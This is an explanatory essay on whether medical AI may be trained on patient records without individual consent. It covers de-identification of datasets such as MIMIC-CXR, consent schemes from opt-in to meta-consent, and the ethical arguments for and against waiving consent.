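# Training medical AI on patient records without individual consent

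## How patient records become training data and what consent would mean

Medical AI models are programs that find patterns in the histories of past patients and apply them to new ones. One may flag a collapsed lung on an X-ray, while another may estimate the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Developers build these models from health records, almost all of which exist because someone needed treatment. Using a record for anything other than the care of the patient it describes is called secondary use. For example, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on Cosmos, a pool of records from more than 300 million patients, built up by hospitals that use software from the US company Epic. Most datasets of this kind were created without asking the patients first.

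### What a record holds and how it leaves the hospital

*The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) defines routinely collected data as health data that people gathered without a research question in mind. MIMIC-IV, a research database that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains typical examples. According to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), it includes diagnosis codes, laboratory results, drug orders, bedside measurements from intensive care, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Coding staff assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay for billing and have little reason to rank them carefully. X-rays and scans are stored in a separate image archive.

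Free-text notes are the most personal part of a patient record because they contain opinions as well as facts. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 43% to 59% of clinical notes, depending on the type of note. A typical example is calling a patient "noncompliant". Training data drawn from notes includes such remarks as well as measurements like blood pressure.

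MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from the same Boston hospital, is a well-documented example of how records become a dataset. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays and reports from the same years, a total of 377,110 images from 65,379 patients. They gave each patient a random number and shifted all of that patient's dates by the same amount, into the 22nd century, which hid the real dates but preserved the time between X-rays. Because scanners sometimes burn a name or birth date into the image, they used a text-recognition program to find writing and black out anything that might identify someone. Another program replaced identifying words in the reports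 with underscores.

The team checked 2,238 reports by hand and found that the program had missed eight of the 9,778 identifying words in them. Most of the eight were staff names and initials, and none was a patient's name. The team deleted them, but at the same rate the full set of 227,835 reports would contain roughly 800 more.

Linking patient records from different sources requires identifying details such as names, so it has to happen before those details are removed. The MIMIC-IV team matched patients against the Massachusetts death registry by name, social security number and date of birth to learn who had died after leaving hospital, and found about 65,800 of them there. Someone therefore handles patients' full identities even when the people who train the model never see them.

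The terms for the resulting data matter in law. De-identified data have lost names and other direct identifiers, but someone with enough other information may still trace them to a person. One US standard lists 18 identifiers to remove. Pseudonymised data replace the name with a code that somebody, usually the hospital, can link back to the person. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify a person in them by any means that people are reasonably likely to use, and data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. Researchers often use these terms carelessly. For example, Chen and colleagues describe the MIMIC-IV records as anonymized and, a few sentences later, as deidentified.

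### How a model learns from records

Some models learn from examples paired with answers, called labels. For chest X-rays, the label often comes from the report a radiologist wrote for a colleague. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* that for CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, a program searched the reports for each finding and sorted the mentions into positive, negative and uncertain. During training, the model makes a guess from each image, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) wherever the guess differs from the label.

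Other models need no labels, because they learn to predict the next medical event. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, built a family of such models, called Comet, from an earlier selection of Cosmos records. They turned each patient's history into a chronological sequence of tokens, short symbols from a fixed vocabulary of 7,105. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for which tenth of all results the value falls in. A drug order takes three, which are parts of the drug's international code. The code for low-dose aspirin, B01AC06, splits into B01, AC and 06. Other tokens mark the passage of time. In words, a short sequence might read: emergency visit begins, chest pain, troponin test, result in the top tenth, aspirin, visit ends, three to six months pass.

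At each position *t* the model has the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training makes the following sum, the loss, as small as possible over all patients:

loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

If the model assigned a probability of one half to the event that came next, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Waxler and colleagues trained a model this way on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. To make a prediction, the model simulates many continuations of one patient's sequence of events. If 12 of 100 simulations contain a stroke within three years, the estimated risk of stroke in that period is 12%.

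Comet's data included no notes or images, and no records from children. Nagarathnam and colleagues' newer model adds vital signs, recorded deaths and 49 million patients under 18, whose parents would usually have had to answer any request for consent. Foresight, a British model of the same type, draws on data for 57 million people in England, according to the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. It runs inside a secure data environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away.

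One patient's share of the training data is tiny. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the median patient in MIMIC-IV has about 340 tokens, although the longest history has more than 221,000. The timing of an objection matters more than the size of the record. A hospital can quickly delete a record from a dataset, but training may already have changed the model's parameters by then, and the sure way to remove the patient's influence is to retrain the model without that record.

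### What asking would mean

Hospitals involve patients to different degrees. Under opt-in consent, a record goes into the dataset only if the patient agreed beforehand. Broad consent is a version of this where one agreement covers a range of future research not yet specified. Under opt-out, the record goes in unless the patient has objected. Some hospitals only give notice, so patients can find out about the use but cannot refuse it, and many do nothing.

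In practice, these arrangements are not sharply distinct. A data protection officer interviewed for *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* doubted that patients who sign a general consent form have AI training in mind. An opt-out only helps patients who hear about it. For *Comparison of Amplicon-Based Next-Generation Sequencing Testing and Immunohistochemical Staining*, a study of lung cancer tests, the Kanagawa Cancer Center in Japan published the opt-out information on its website, where some patients may never have seen it.

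Much depends on how a hospital treats patients who don't answer its consent question. *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* describes a hospital that followed up 700 such patients. Of these, 316 agreed and 47 refused, so 87% of those who answered said yes. Many had overlooked the question or thought they had already agreed. The remaining 337, almost half, gave no answer, mostly because the hospital couldn't reach them: 201 had no telephone number on file, and 72 could not be reached in three attempts. The records of all 337 would be included in the dataset under an opt-out system but not under an opt-in one.

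That hospital was dealing with recent patients. Retrospective records, which already exist when a project begins, are harder, because the people in them have moved, changed their numbers or died. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, went back to 2,471 people from three lung cancer studies, some of whom had heard nothing for ten years. They found that 627 had died. Of the 1,833 they tried to reach:

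- 42% signed a new consent form
- 37% could not be found
- 14% said yes on the telephone but never sent the form back
- 5% refused
- under 2% were too ill

The effort cost about $48 a person. Nearly half of the original participants had lung cancer, so the share of deaths is higher than it would be in an ordinary group of patients. But all of them had once volunteered for research and given a sample, so they had more reason to answer the letter than somebody who had one X-ray for a cough.

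In intensive care, the chance to ask for consent can pass within weeks. *Retrospective consent in critical care* reports that death or discharge ruled out later consent for 44% of patients. Asking can also do harm. In an Irish breast cancer project described in *What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*, family doctors advised against contact 104 times, for reasons that included dementia and a family's grief. Still, after a year's work, 76% of the 812 patients and relatives contacted had replied, though the project had to exclude 22% of those who replied because of mistakes on their forms.

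There is also a privacy argument against asking for consent. *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay* studied 2,274 heart failure patients without using AI. The researchers did not have the patients' names, and they and their ethics committee argued that obtaining names just to request consent would have raised the study's main risk. This argument is much weaker when the hospital, which already has the names, sends the requests itself.

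### Consent in the best-known public datasets

The usual way around these difficulties is a waiver of consent, a decision by an authorised body, generally an ethics committee, that a project may use records without asking the patients. Ethics committees review research on people (they are called institutional review boards in the US and research ethics boards in Canada), and the legal tests they apply differ between countries. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) give the approval status of the public datasets they used to compare image models.

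| Dataset | Contents and origin | Ethics approval | Patient consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, MIMIC-IV | Chest X-rays; hospital records (Boston) | Yes | Waived |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays (Stanford) | Yes | Waived |
| VinDr-CXR, VinDr-Mammo | Chest X-rays; mammograms (Vietnam) | Yes | Waived |
| VinDr-PCXR | Children's chest X-rays (Vietnam) | Yes | Waived |
| TAIX-Ray | Bedside chest X-rays (Aachen) | Yes | Waived |
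| NCT-CRC | Bowel tissue (Heidelberg, Mannheim) | Yes | Given for tissue-bank samples, waived for archive samples |
| BCN20000 | Skin images (Barcelona) | Yes | Given by every participant |
| HAM10000 | Skin images (approved in Vienna and Queensland) | Yes | Not mentioned |
| PadChest | Chest X-rays (Alicante) | Yes, committee not named | Not mentioned |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, ReXGradient-160K | Chest X-rays (US) | None reported | None reported |
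| PatchCamelyon | Tissue images (Netherlands) | None reported | None reported |
| MSK images of ISIC 2019 | Skin images | None reported | None reported |
| APTOS, Messidor-2 | Eye photographs (India, France) | None reported | None reported |

Only one of these seventeen collections had consent from everybody in it. The seventeen are the sets that one research group needed, so the proportions may not represent the field, but several of the sets are standard material for chest X-ray models. Where no committee review is recorded, outsiders cannot tell whether one took place.

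The committee waived individual consent for MIMIC-CXR on the grounds that the project did not affect anyone's care and the team had removed all protected health information. Later users of the data rely on the same waiver. The developers of RAD-DINO, TorchXRayVision and MedGemma, three widely available medical image models, all list MIMIC-CXR among their training data. New users take a course on research ethics and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. They do not ask the patients for consent. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* gives the usual justification, that the original approval, waiver and release conditions already permit secondary research.

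A single project can use some scans with patients' consent and others without it. *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* combines scans from Cambridge, where every participant had consented in a clinical trial, with scans from Aachen and Zurich, where ethics committees had waived the consent requirement.

### An invented X-ray project

Laws on waivers are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose a hospital group and a company want to train a model on 400,000 chest X-rays from 2012 to 2022, together with the radiologists' reports. The model would flag abnormal findings, and the company plans to sell it. Hospital staff would extract the images, replace names with codes, shift the dates and black out any writing before the company received anything. This is close to real practice. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph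 interpretation in clinical practice*, staff at three Chinese hospitals who already had access to the records de-identified them on site, under a waiver. In the hypothetical project, the hospitals keep the list linking codes to names, so the data are pseudonymised. None of the patients has agreed to research use or been told about the plan.

MIMIC-CXR has nearly six images per patient. At that ratio, the 400,000 X-rays would come from about 70,000 people, but most other collections have fewer images per patient, so the true number could well be over 100,000. Writing to 70,000 people and phoning those who did not reply would cost about $3.3 million at the rate Cote and colleagues paid, before inflation. Messaging patients who have online accounts would be cheaper. The oldest X-rays are now fourteen years old. Cote and colleagues were looking for people after a shorter gap and still failed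 to find more than a third of them.

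## The case for asking each patient first

On the strictest view, the hospitals in the hypothetical X-ray project have to write to all 70,000 people and use only the records of those who say yes. People who hold this view can accept that the model would help future patients, but they think its usefulness does not settle who gets to decide about the records.

*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) sets out the position in detail. Thomas Ploug, a philosopher at Aalborg University in Denmark, asks only that a person receive adequate information and then choose, free of undue influence, whether to take part. He treats whether that choice covers one project or a wide range of research as a separate question.

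### Why permission matters

The simplest argument is that a record describes one person's body and life, so that person should decide what others do with it. Ploug adds that nobody else can make this decision, because people weigh their privacy against helping others very differently, and an ethics committee cannot know how a particular patient would weigh them. He would keep committees as an extra safeguard, since they sometimes spot dangers that patients miss, but he objects to their power to excuse researchers from asking patients.

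To get treatment, patients tell doctors things they might tell nobody else. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, point out that this trust typically rests on professional standards and social norms, not explicit promises. A hospital can therefore damage it by surprising patients, even without breaking a written rule. Ploug cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients withheld information from health staff because of privacy worries, which can lead to worse care and worse data. Those worries were about health records in general, so the figures don't show that training a model without consent makes patients withhold information.

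Hatherley and colleagues also ask what would remain of the case for consent if nobody's privacy were at risk. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model's parameters, so the records never leave the hospital. They imagine James, a patient with a history of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. He discovers that his data are helping to train a model that scores people's attractiveness before and after nose surgery. When he tries to withdraw his consent, an administrator tells him the hospital never needed it, since no third party received anything. James objects to helping with a project he thinks is wrong, not to a leak.

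The example involves some harm, because James's self-esteem collapses after he finds out. To separate the wrong from the harm, suppose he never learns of the project. Ploug's comparison of records with taxes gives a reason to think the hospital still had a duty to ask him, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone suffering. A state may fund research from taxes without asking each taxpayer about each study. But money is impersonal and can go to anything, whereas a record is about someone and contributes directly to a particular result. Ploug concludes that people who contribute records carry more responsibility for what comes of them than taxpayers do, and express more of themselves in contributing.

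The direct link looks weak when a model learns from 118 million patients, as Comet did. A defender can answer that James did not want to take part at all, however small his share. Hatherley and colleagues say only that consent may be necessary, and they allow that a duty to contribute to research might weaken the requirement where a project carries little risk and serves the public.

Objections like James's concern one particular use of the data, so asking patients for general consent to research would not reveal them. In *Informed consent and registry-based research*, Ploug and Søren Holm use a Danish example to argue that research on religious circumcision can bring stigma and social pressure on the people it describes, no matter how hospitals came to record the data. Patients might also object to commercial use. The company in the X-ray project plans to sell its model, and a patient might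 gladly help a university but not a company's shareholders. *Data is the new oil* argues that because health data have become valuable, rules requiring explicit consent, such as Ireland's of 2018, may be justified despite the delay they can cause.

### Therapy transcripts

These arguments are strongest where the information is most intimate. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, discuss companies that train AI on transcripts of therapy sessions. They cite a press report suggesting that Lyra Health, a US company that provides therapy through employers, has used de-identified transcripts to develop a chatbot. Clinics also record sessions to train human therapists, but usually less than once a year, and only after the patient has signed a separate consent form that they can later revoke. Digital platforms can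 record every session, and most rely on users clicking "I agree" to terms of service that few people read. An employee offered therapy through such a platform must accept the terms or go without the therapy.

Larrauri and colleagues want regulators, payers and health systems to require opt-in consent for AI training, on a form separate from the consent to treatment. The form would explain in plain language which data the company will use, what it will derive from them, what it is building and under which commercial arrangements. They also want patients to lead oversight, with seats on governance boards and on panels that audit algorithms. Individual consent cannot replace this oversight, because a model trained on data from people who agreed may still let an employer or insurer profile people who refused.

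They concede that separate consent may create barriers for some users and that patient-led governance may slow innovation. They also distinguish therapy transcripts from routine clinical care, so their argument needs further work before it can apply to chest X-rays. Still, the X-ray patients have agreed to even less than Lyra's users, since nobody showed them any terms.

### Ploug's answers to his critics

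In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (2016), Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian argue that patients have a duty of "easy rescue" to share their records, because sharing is a small burden and may help others a great deal. Ploug replies that a duty of rescue is a duty to prevent harm. If a small burden and a large benefit were enough to create a duty, he argues, a passer-by would have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child playing happily in a pond.

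Ploug then considers two genuine versions of the duty. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that people must prevent bad things whenever they can without giving up anything comparably important. Ploug replies that a records study may find nothing, or nothing that reaches a clinic, while giving blood or money for famine relief prevents harm more reliably. Patricia Greenspan limits the individual's duty to emergencies that a person comes across, and medical research is rarely one. Ploug concludes that on either version, people have a general duty to help others but may choose how. However, sharing a record uses up nothing, so a patient can do that and also give blood, which weakens the comparison between the two.

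Ploug's second reply is to the claim that such research is practically harmless. Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate that a person's electronic record at a US health care provider has a 0.02% chance of being breached each year. Ploug says that leaks are only part of the harm. He describes a study of registry data that found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than the average person. A finding like that can encourage prejudice against fat people even if every record stays secret.

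The risk is real, but individual consent is a poor remedy for it. Refusing doesn't protect a patient from the stigma if enough others agree. Ploug answers that people who hear about a project beforehand can protest, press the researchers to redesign it and urge others to refuse. That is a reason to tell patients about each project, though publishing a list of projects would achieve much the same thing.

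The third argument is that asking produces consent bias, a systematic difference between the patients who agree and the whole patient population, and so leads to false results. Ploug's main reply is that bias may make voluntary data less useful, but it cannot create a duty to share data if people had no such duty before. He adds that a difference in age or income between the two groups does not always distort a result, and that statisticians can correct for some of the bias. Others dispute this, according to *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*.

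### Broad, dynamic and meta-consent

Broad consent is the form of consent that takes the least effort from everyone involved. At a rheumatology clinic in Düsseldorf, a staff member explained a European research platform to each patient and handed over a form with eight yes-or-no items. Richter, Becker and colleagues (2026) report in *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* that 292 of 390 patients signed. A signature covered existing records and those of the next five years. Each conversation took up to 15 minutes, so asking the 70,000 people in the X-ray project the same way would take up to 17,500 hours.

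Dynamic consent adds a website where people can later change their choices. The CHRIS study, a long-running health study in South Tyrol, northern Italy, has used it since 2011. According to *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study*, participants get a brochure at home, watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, ask an assistant questions and then fill in the consent page. They must agree to some items, such as data storage, but can choose freely on others, such as sharing their data with partners. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, found that few of the 13,393 participants changed their answers, although participants valued the option. The film cut the time staff spent explaining from about 20 minutes to five.

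An Australian genetic screening project offered 18,212 people a similar choice. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23.5% answered the detailed questions about future use, while the rest gave broad consent. The response rate depended heavily on the website's design. About seven in ten of the people who enrolled online never opened the page with the questions, but all 132 who went through the page with a staff member answered. Only 282 people ever changed an answer, and about 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. Both studies involved people who had already volunteered for research, so hospital patients may be even less interested.

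Under meta-consent, which Ploug and Holm devised, people decide in advance when they want to be asked. For each kind of data and research, they can opt to be asked about every project, give broad consent, allow everything or refuse everything. A patient might allow all university research on her hospital record but want a say on each commercial project. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) reports a Danish trial of a smartphone app for this. Of the 1,000 people invited, 221 completed it, typically in four to five minutes. Only one of them refused all research on patient records. For private commercial research, 62% wanted to be asked every time, compared with 30% for public research.

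The Düsseldorf form covered public and commercial research in a single item, and 97% of those who signed said yes to it and nobody said no. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that bundling both kinds of research hides an objection many people have. But if most people want a request for each commercial project, as the Danish result suggests, a busy hospital would send them a great many requests.

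How a hospital asks for consent matters as much as which consent design it picks. *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* covers 101,437 new patients at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, who were asked online before their first visit or in person at the reception desk. 65% agreed, 8% refused and 27% gave no answer. One employee coordinated the scheme, working on it one day a week. Each reminder raised the response rate by at least three percentage points, and calls to the help desk rose from about 50 a day to 300. *REPRESENT* reports that Geneva's university hospital mailed its form to 44,819 patients, of whom 23% agreed and 64% never answered.

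Radboud also provides some of the best evidence for asking. Under its old opt-out system, an internal check found that about nine in ten patients did not know about secondary use, and fewer than 1% objected. Once staff asked patients directly, 11% of those who answered refused. Some may have misunderstood the question or been in a hurry. Even so, the old objection rate was clearly a poor measure of how many patients agreed.

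### Where the position is weakest

Many people do not read what they sign. In Düsseldorf, fewer than 1% of the patients asked anything about the form's content, and six signed it without ticking a single box. None of the people who refused had looked at the document. Ploug and Holm themselves worry that people who face too many requests will start to answer out of habit, and that consent will then no longer protect them. They propose letting people choose how often to answer. That may not be enough. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) tested two consent screens with seven heart patients, who wanted both more control and less effort. Several wanted to be told about any use of AI at the start. A defender of individual consent can still make the smaller claim that even an unread form lets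 people who already know they object say no.

A harder objection is that consent to AI training cannot be informed, because nobody knows what the model will later do. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who train general-purpose models on brain recordings that others collected decades ago. Consent forms from that time could not have mentioned this use. Larrauri and colleagues acknowledge that the later uses of data in language models are hard to anticipate, yet they want a consent form that explains the purpose.

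One reply is to tell patients about the uncertainty. In *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients*, Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues (2026) want researchers to explain which traits a model might infer, and to tell patients that training is practically irreversible and that nobody can be sure what future models will do. A patient could then agree to a narrow study but refuse to have the same data used for a language model. Ploug and Holm think general information is enough for many people, and that the others can insist on being asked about each project.

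These replies work well for the X-ray project, which has one purpose and one company and could be described in half a page. They work less well for a model like Comet, which can estimate the risk of almost anything in a record. Dynamic consent does not solve this problem, because patients who withdraw after training do so too late.

Asking each patient first is hardest when patients cannot answer. Ploug and Holm suggest using email and apps, but these cannot reach patients who have died. In four German emergency departments, *Broad consent in the emergency department* found that only 49% of the 1,138 patients approached were capable of giving consent. A language barrier was often the reason the others were not. Radboud, which has more than 2.3 million patient files, did not try to ask its existing patients.

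The usual reply is to start asking now and leave the old records alone. Radboud collected consent from 66,214 people in about three and a half years, roughly as many as there are in MIMIC-CXR, though only some of them will have had a chest X-ray. Asking early also lets patients decide what should happen to their data when they die, as CHRIS participants do. But researchers would have to wait years for a dataset that hospitals already hold, and asking doesn't settle what to do with the records of people who never answer. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a statement by the British campaign group medConfidential, urges researchers to use the data "of those who want it used" and to leave out anyone who objects. More than a quarter of Radboud's patients neither agreed nor objected, and the hospital's follow-up calls suggest that an opt-in rule leaves out many who would have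 agreed.

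## The case for using records without asking

Several ethicists and doctors argue that hospitals don't need patients' consent, either because patients owe it to other people to let their records be used or because a use with almost no risk requires no permission. On their view, it doesn't matter that some patients never answer, and the hospitals in the X-ray project could use all 400,000 images without writing to anyone. But each of these writers attaches conditions, and the company's plan to sell the model would violate some of those conditions.

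### The duty of easy rescue

Porsdam Mann and colleagues begin with Singer's best-known example. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. They extend this to cases where many people each do a little. If everyone could post a few millilitres of blood in a special vial, and this ended the blood shortage, everyone ought to do it. Applied to records, their argument has four steps:

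1. When a contribution costs each person little and the joint benefit is large, each person ought to contribute.
2. Research on health records can bring large benefits, for example by revealing the side effects of a common drug.
3. The main cost to each patient is a slightly higher risk of a privacy breach, and this risk is minimal.
4. Patients therefore ought to contribute their records, and researchers may use them without consent.

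For the third step, they compare the 0.02% yearly chance of a breach at a health care provider with the 0.7% yearly chance of being injured on the road in the US. They add that refusing gives little protection, because the record stays on the hospital's computers either way. The 0.02% leaves out companies that manage data for providers, which they exclude because such companies do not carry out health research. That makes sense for a university study but less so for the X-ray project, where a company would hold the images, though without names. With those companies included, they estimate that large breaches affect about 1.07 million records a year, or 0.33% of the population. That is still below the risk of a road injury, and many breaches harm nobody, so the third step seems sound as far as breaches go.

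Ploug doubted the second step because a records study may find nothing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare sharing a record to signing an organ donor card, which may also never help anybody. They argue that a lower chance of benefit reduces the sacrifice the duty can require, but that sharing a record requires almost no sacrifice.

Ploug's other point, that medical research is rarely an emergency, is harder to answer. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* likewise limits the duty to people at the scene of something like an accident. That description doesn't really fit 70,000 people whose old X-rays might help other patients some years from now.

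Porsdam Mann and colleagues limit their proposal to research of significant medical or public health value that researchers could not do with data already available. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers should ask for consent where they can, and may proceed without it only if the benefits very clearly outweigh the likely harm. If grave harm is a real possibility, the research should not happen outside a national or international emergency. They also want public funds to compensate anyone harmed by a leak, without requiring proof of fault. They count mental health among the sensitive topics that can raise the risk, so their argument supports using chest X-rays much more strongly than using the therapy transcripts that worry Larrauri and colleagues.

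### Fairness to earlier patients

A second argument is that patients ought to let researchers use their records because they benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' illnesses. Someone who enjoys the results of a shared effort but refuses to do a fair share is free-riding, which wrongs those who did theirs. Letting researchers use one's record is a fair share. Unlike the argument from rescue, this one doesn't depend on an emergency.

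Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, name fairness as one possible ground for a duty to take part in research, along with helping people in need and supporting public goods. They don't choose between the three. They take the duty from earlier writers and ask what it implies for health records.

The philosopher Iain Brassington objects that people already pay for research through their taxes. Chan and Harris (2009), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, reply that paying taxes does not automatically settle the debt, since people may owe time or a personal contribution as well as money. Ballantyne and Schaefer add that research needs data about people as well as funding. That is true, but it shows only that somebody has to supply the data. The debt is also odd because many of the earlier patients whose records built today's knowledge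 never agreed to help, so they were not partners in a shared effort the way volunteers in a drug trial were.

Ballantyne and Schaefer give a separate argument for treating records as a public resource, but only in public health systems. These records cover nearly all citizens, can answer important questions about health, and were produced by staff and computers paid for with public money. They think some of this reasoning may also apply to private hospitals, but they do not argue for it.

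Many countries let researchers use patient records without consent only if asking would be impracticable, meaning they could not reasonably carry out the project if they had to ask. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop that condition, so researchers could use the records even when writing to every patient would be easy. In exchange, researchers would have to show that the project serves the public good. Sponsors could not suppress results, and nobody could patent or commercialise them. Ethics committees would publish their minutes, including those for rejected projects, and anyone could search a database of approved studies.

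### The learning health system

*An ethics framework for a learning health care system* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) begins by criticising US regulation, which since the 1970s has treated research and care as separate activities and watched research much more closely. In a learning health system, staff routinely study the care they give and use the results to improve it. Faden and colleagues describe a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from tubes placed in large veins in intensive care. It saved thousands of lives, yet concerns about research oversight almost stopped its expansion. They estimate that about 30,000 people a year die unnecessarily from such infections in the US, and few people demand oversight of that.

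Kass and others have questioned each of the distinctions drawn between research and ordinary care. *Towards a national genomics medicine service* summarizes their argument that ordinary care also involves systematic data collection and exposes patients to burdens and privacy risks that bring them no benefit.

Faden and colleagues argue that everyone has an interest in good, fair and affordable care. A health system can provide such care only if it keeps learning, and to learn efficiently it needs information about as many patients as possible. They conclude that patients have a duty to contribute, and they would make contributing a condition of treatment in such a system. Like the free-riding argument, theirs also appeals to fairness between patients over time.

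This is one of seven obligations in their framework and the only one that falls on patients. The other six bind researchers, clinicians or the institutions that run and pay for care:

- respect patients' rights and dignity
- respect clinicians' judgement
- give each patient the best possible care
- avoid exposing patients to non-clinical risks, such as a loss of privacy
- reduce unjust inequalities
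- keep learning from the care they provide

Patients probably have to accept reviews of their de-identified records if the review is reasonably likely to improve care and the data are secure, though they do not have to join a trial of a new device. Hospitals must tell patients about these reviews, for example through waiting-room notices and a public list of current projects. *Genomic testing in healthcare* quotes a later argument by Kass and Faden that research ethics has wrongly reduced respect for patients to informed consent. They also want hospitals to involve patients and to show that the results reach the clinic.

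The argument works best when a health system uses what it learns from its own records to change its care. It fits the X-ray project less well, because patients at these hospitals benefit only if the hospitals get the finished product. Doubts about the line between research and care could also justify closer scrutiny of care rather than less scrutiny of research. *What makes public health studies ethical?* presents a similar framework but rejects calls to exempt such work from ethics review. Faden and colleagues leave the question of which projects need prior review or consent to later work.

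### Clinical images as a public good

David Larson, a professor of radiology at Stanford, and four colleagues applied this framework to AI in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Their central idea, according to the abstract quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA 2021, a Focus on the Ethics of AI in Radiology* (2021), is that once an image such as an X-ray has served its purpose in treating a patient, it becomes a public good, to be used for future patients. In their view, neither the patient nor the hospital owns it in the usual sense.

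That step needs more support. A letter has served its purpose once somebody has read it, but it doesn't then belong to the public. An old X-ray may also still matter for care, because a radiologist may want to compare it with a new one. In an interview with Borfitz (2020), in *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*, Larson also argues that people have benefited from health systems' research for centuries and should not be able to withhold data that could help others. So the proposal rests more on the fairness argument than on the images having already been used.

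Ridley reports in *New framework could support ethical data sharing for AI* that developers need no further consent if privacy is protected, the data are aggregated, the institution oversees their use, and patients can learn about it when they agree to treatment, on a public website or by some other convenient means. An outside organisation must accept the same duties as the hospital, keep to the agreed purposes, never try to identify anyone and not pass the data on without the hospital's permission. The framework's abstract dispenses with consent only where asking would be too costly or burdensome, a more cautious position than Ballantyne and Schaefer's. But the Radiological Society of North America explains in *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020) that patients would not necessarily have a right to opt out.

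Megan Doerr, a genetic counsellor at the research organisation Sage Bionetworks, told Borfitz that she too believes in a duty to contribute. But she doubts the promise of privacy, because de-identified records become easier to trace as more data become available to compare them with. She wants people harmed by misuse to have a legal right to compensation, and asks who would punish offenders once many groups had access.

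*Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* goes further and suggests that a US state could set up a corporation, run as a public utility, and require clinics to give it access to their screening images. The images would stay at the clinics.

### The argument from representation

One of the researchers behind Foresight, a model built on English national records, defended large-scale use in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*. He said that a model can benefit patients with every condition only if its training data cover all those conditions, and that national data include minority groups and rare diseases that research often leaves out. Angela Wood of Health Data Research UK, quoted by King's College London, hopes that including everyone will help reduce health inequalities.

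The British Heart Foundation goes too far when it says that data on the whole population let the model make unbiased predictions. Hatherley and colleagues point out that more records cannot correct unequal care. Black patients tend to get weaker pain relief than white patients who report the same pain, and a model trained on all their records would still learn from that pattern.

The need for many records from each group also does not mean that any particular person must be included. One missing record among 57 million makes no noticeable difference, although thousands of refusals from the same group might. The case for including each individual is strongest for very rare diseases, where a few refusals could leave a model with almost nothing to learn from. But patients with these diseases are also the easiest to identify, so Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that research on them may carry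 more than minimal risk. They are therefore among the people least clearly covered by the duty of easy rescue.

### From a duty to give to a right to take

Even if patients ought to share their records, that alone doesn't entitle a hospital to use them without asking, just as nobody may force people to visit a sick friend even if they ought to. Ballantyne and Schaefer accept that a duty alone does not justify compulsion, and they would not force anyone into a drug trial. But they argue that records are different because using them doesn't involve touching the patient's body, and losing control of data does not directly affect the course of a person's life. Faden and colleagues likewise think that respecting autonomy mainly means letting people shape their lives according to their values, and that many health care decisions have little effect on this.

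This is plausible for most chest X-rays, but it was not true of James, who found the nose surgery project deeply at odds with his values. A hospital that never asks cannot find out which patients are like him. A right to object would let these patients identify themselves with little harm to the project. This is a reason to reject the part of Larson's proposal that would let hospitals refuse opt-outs.

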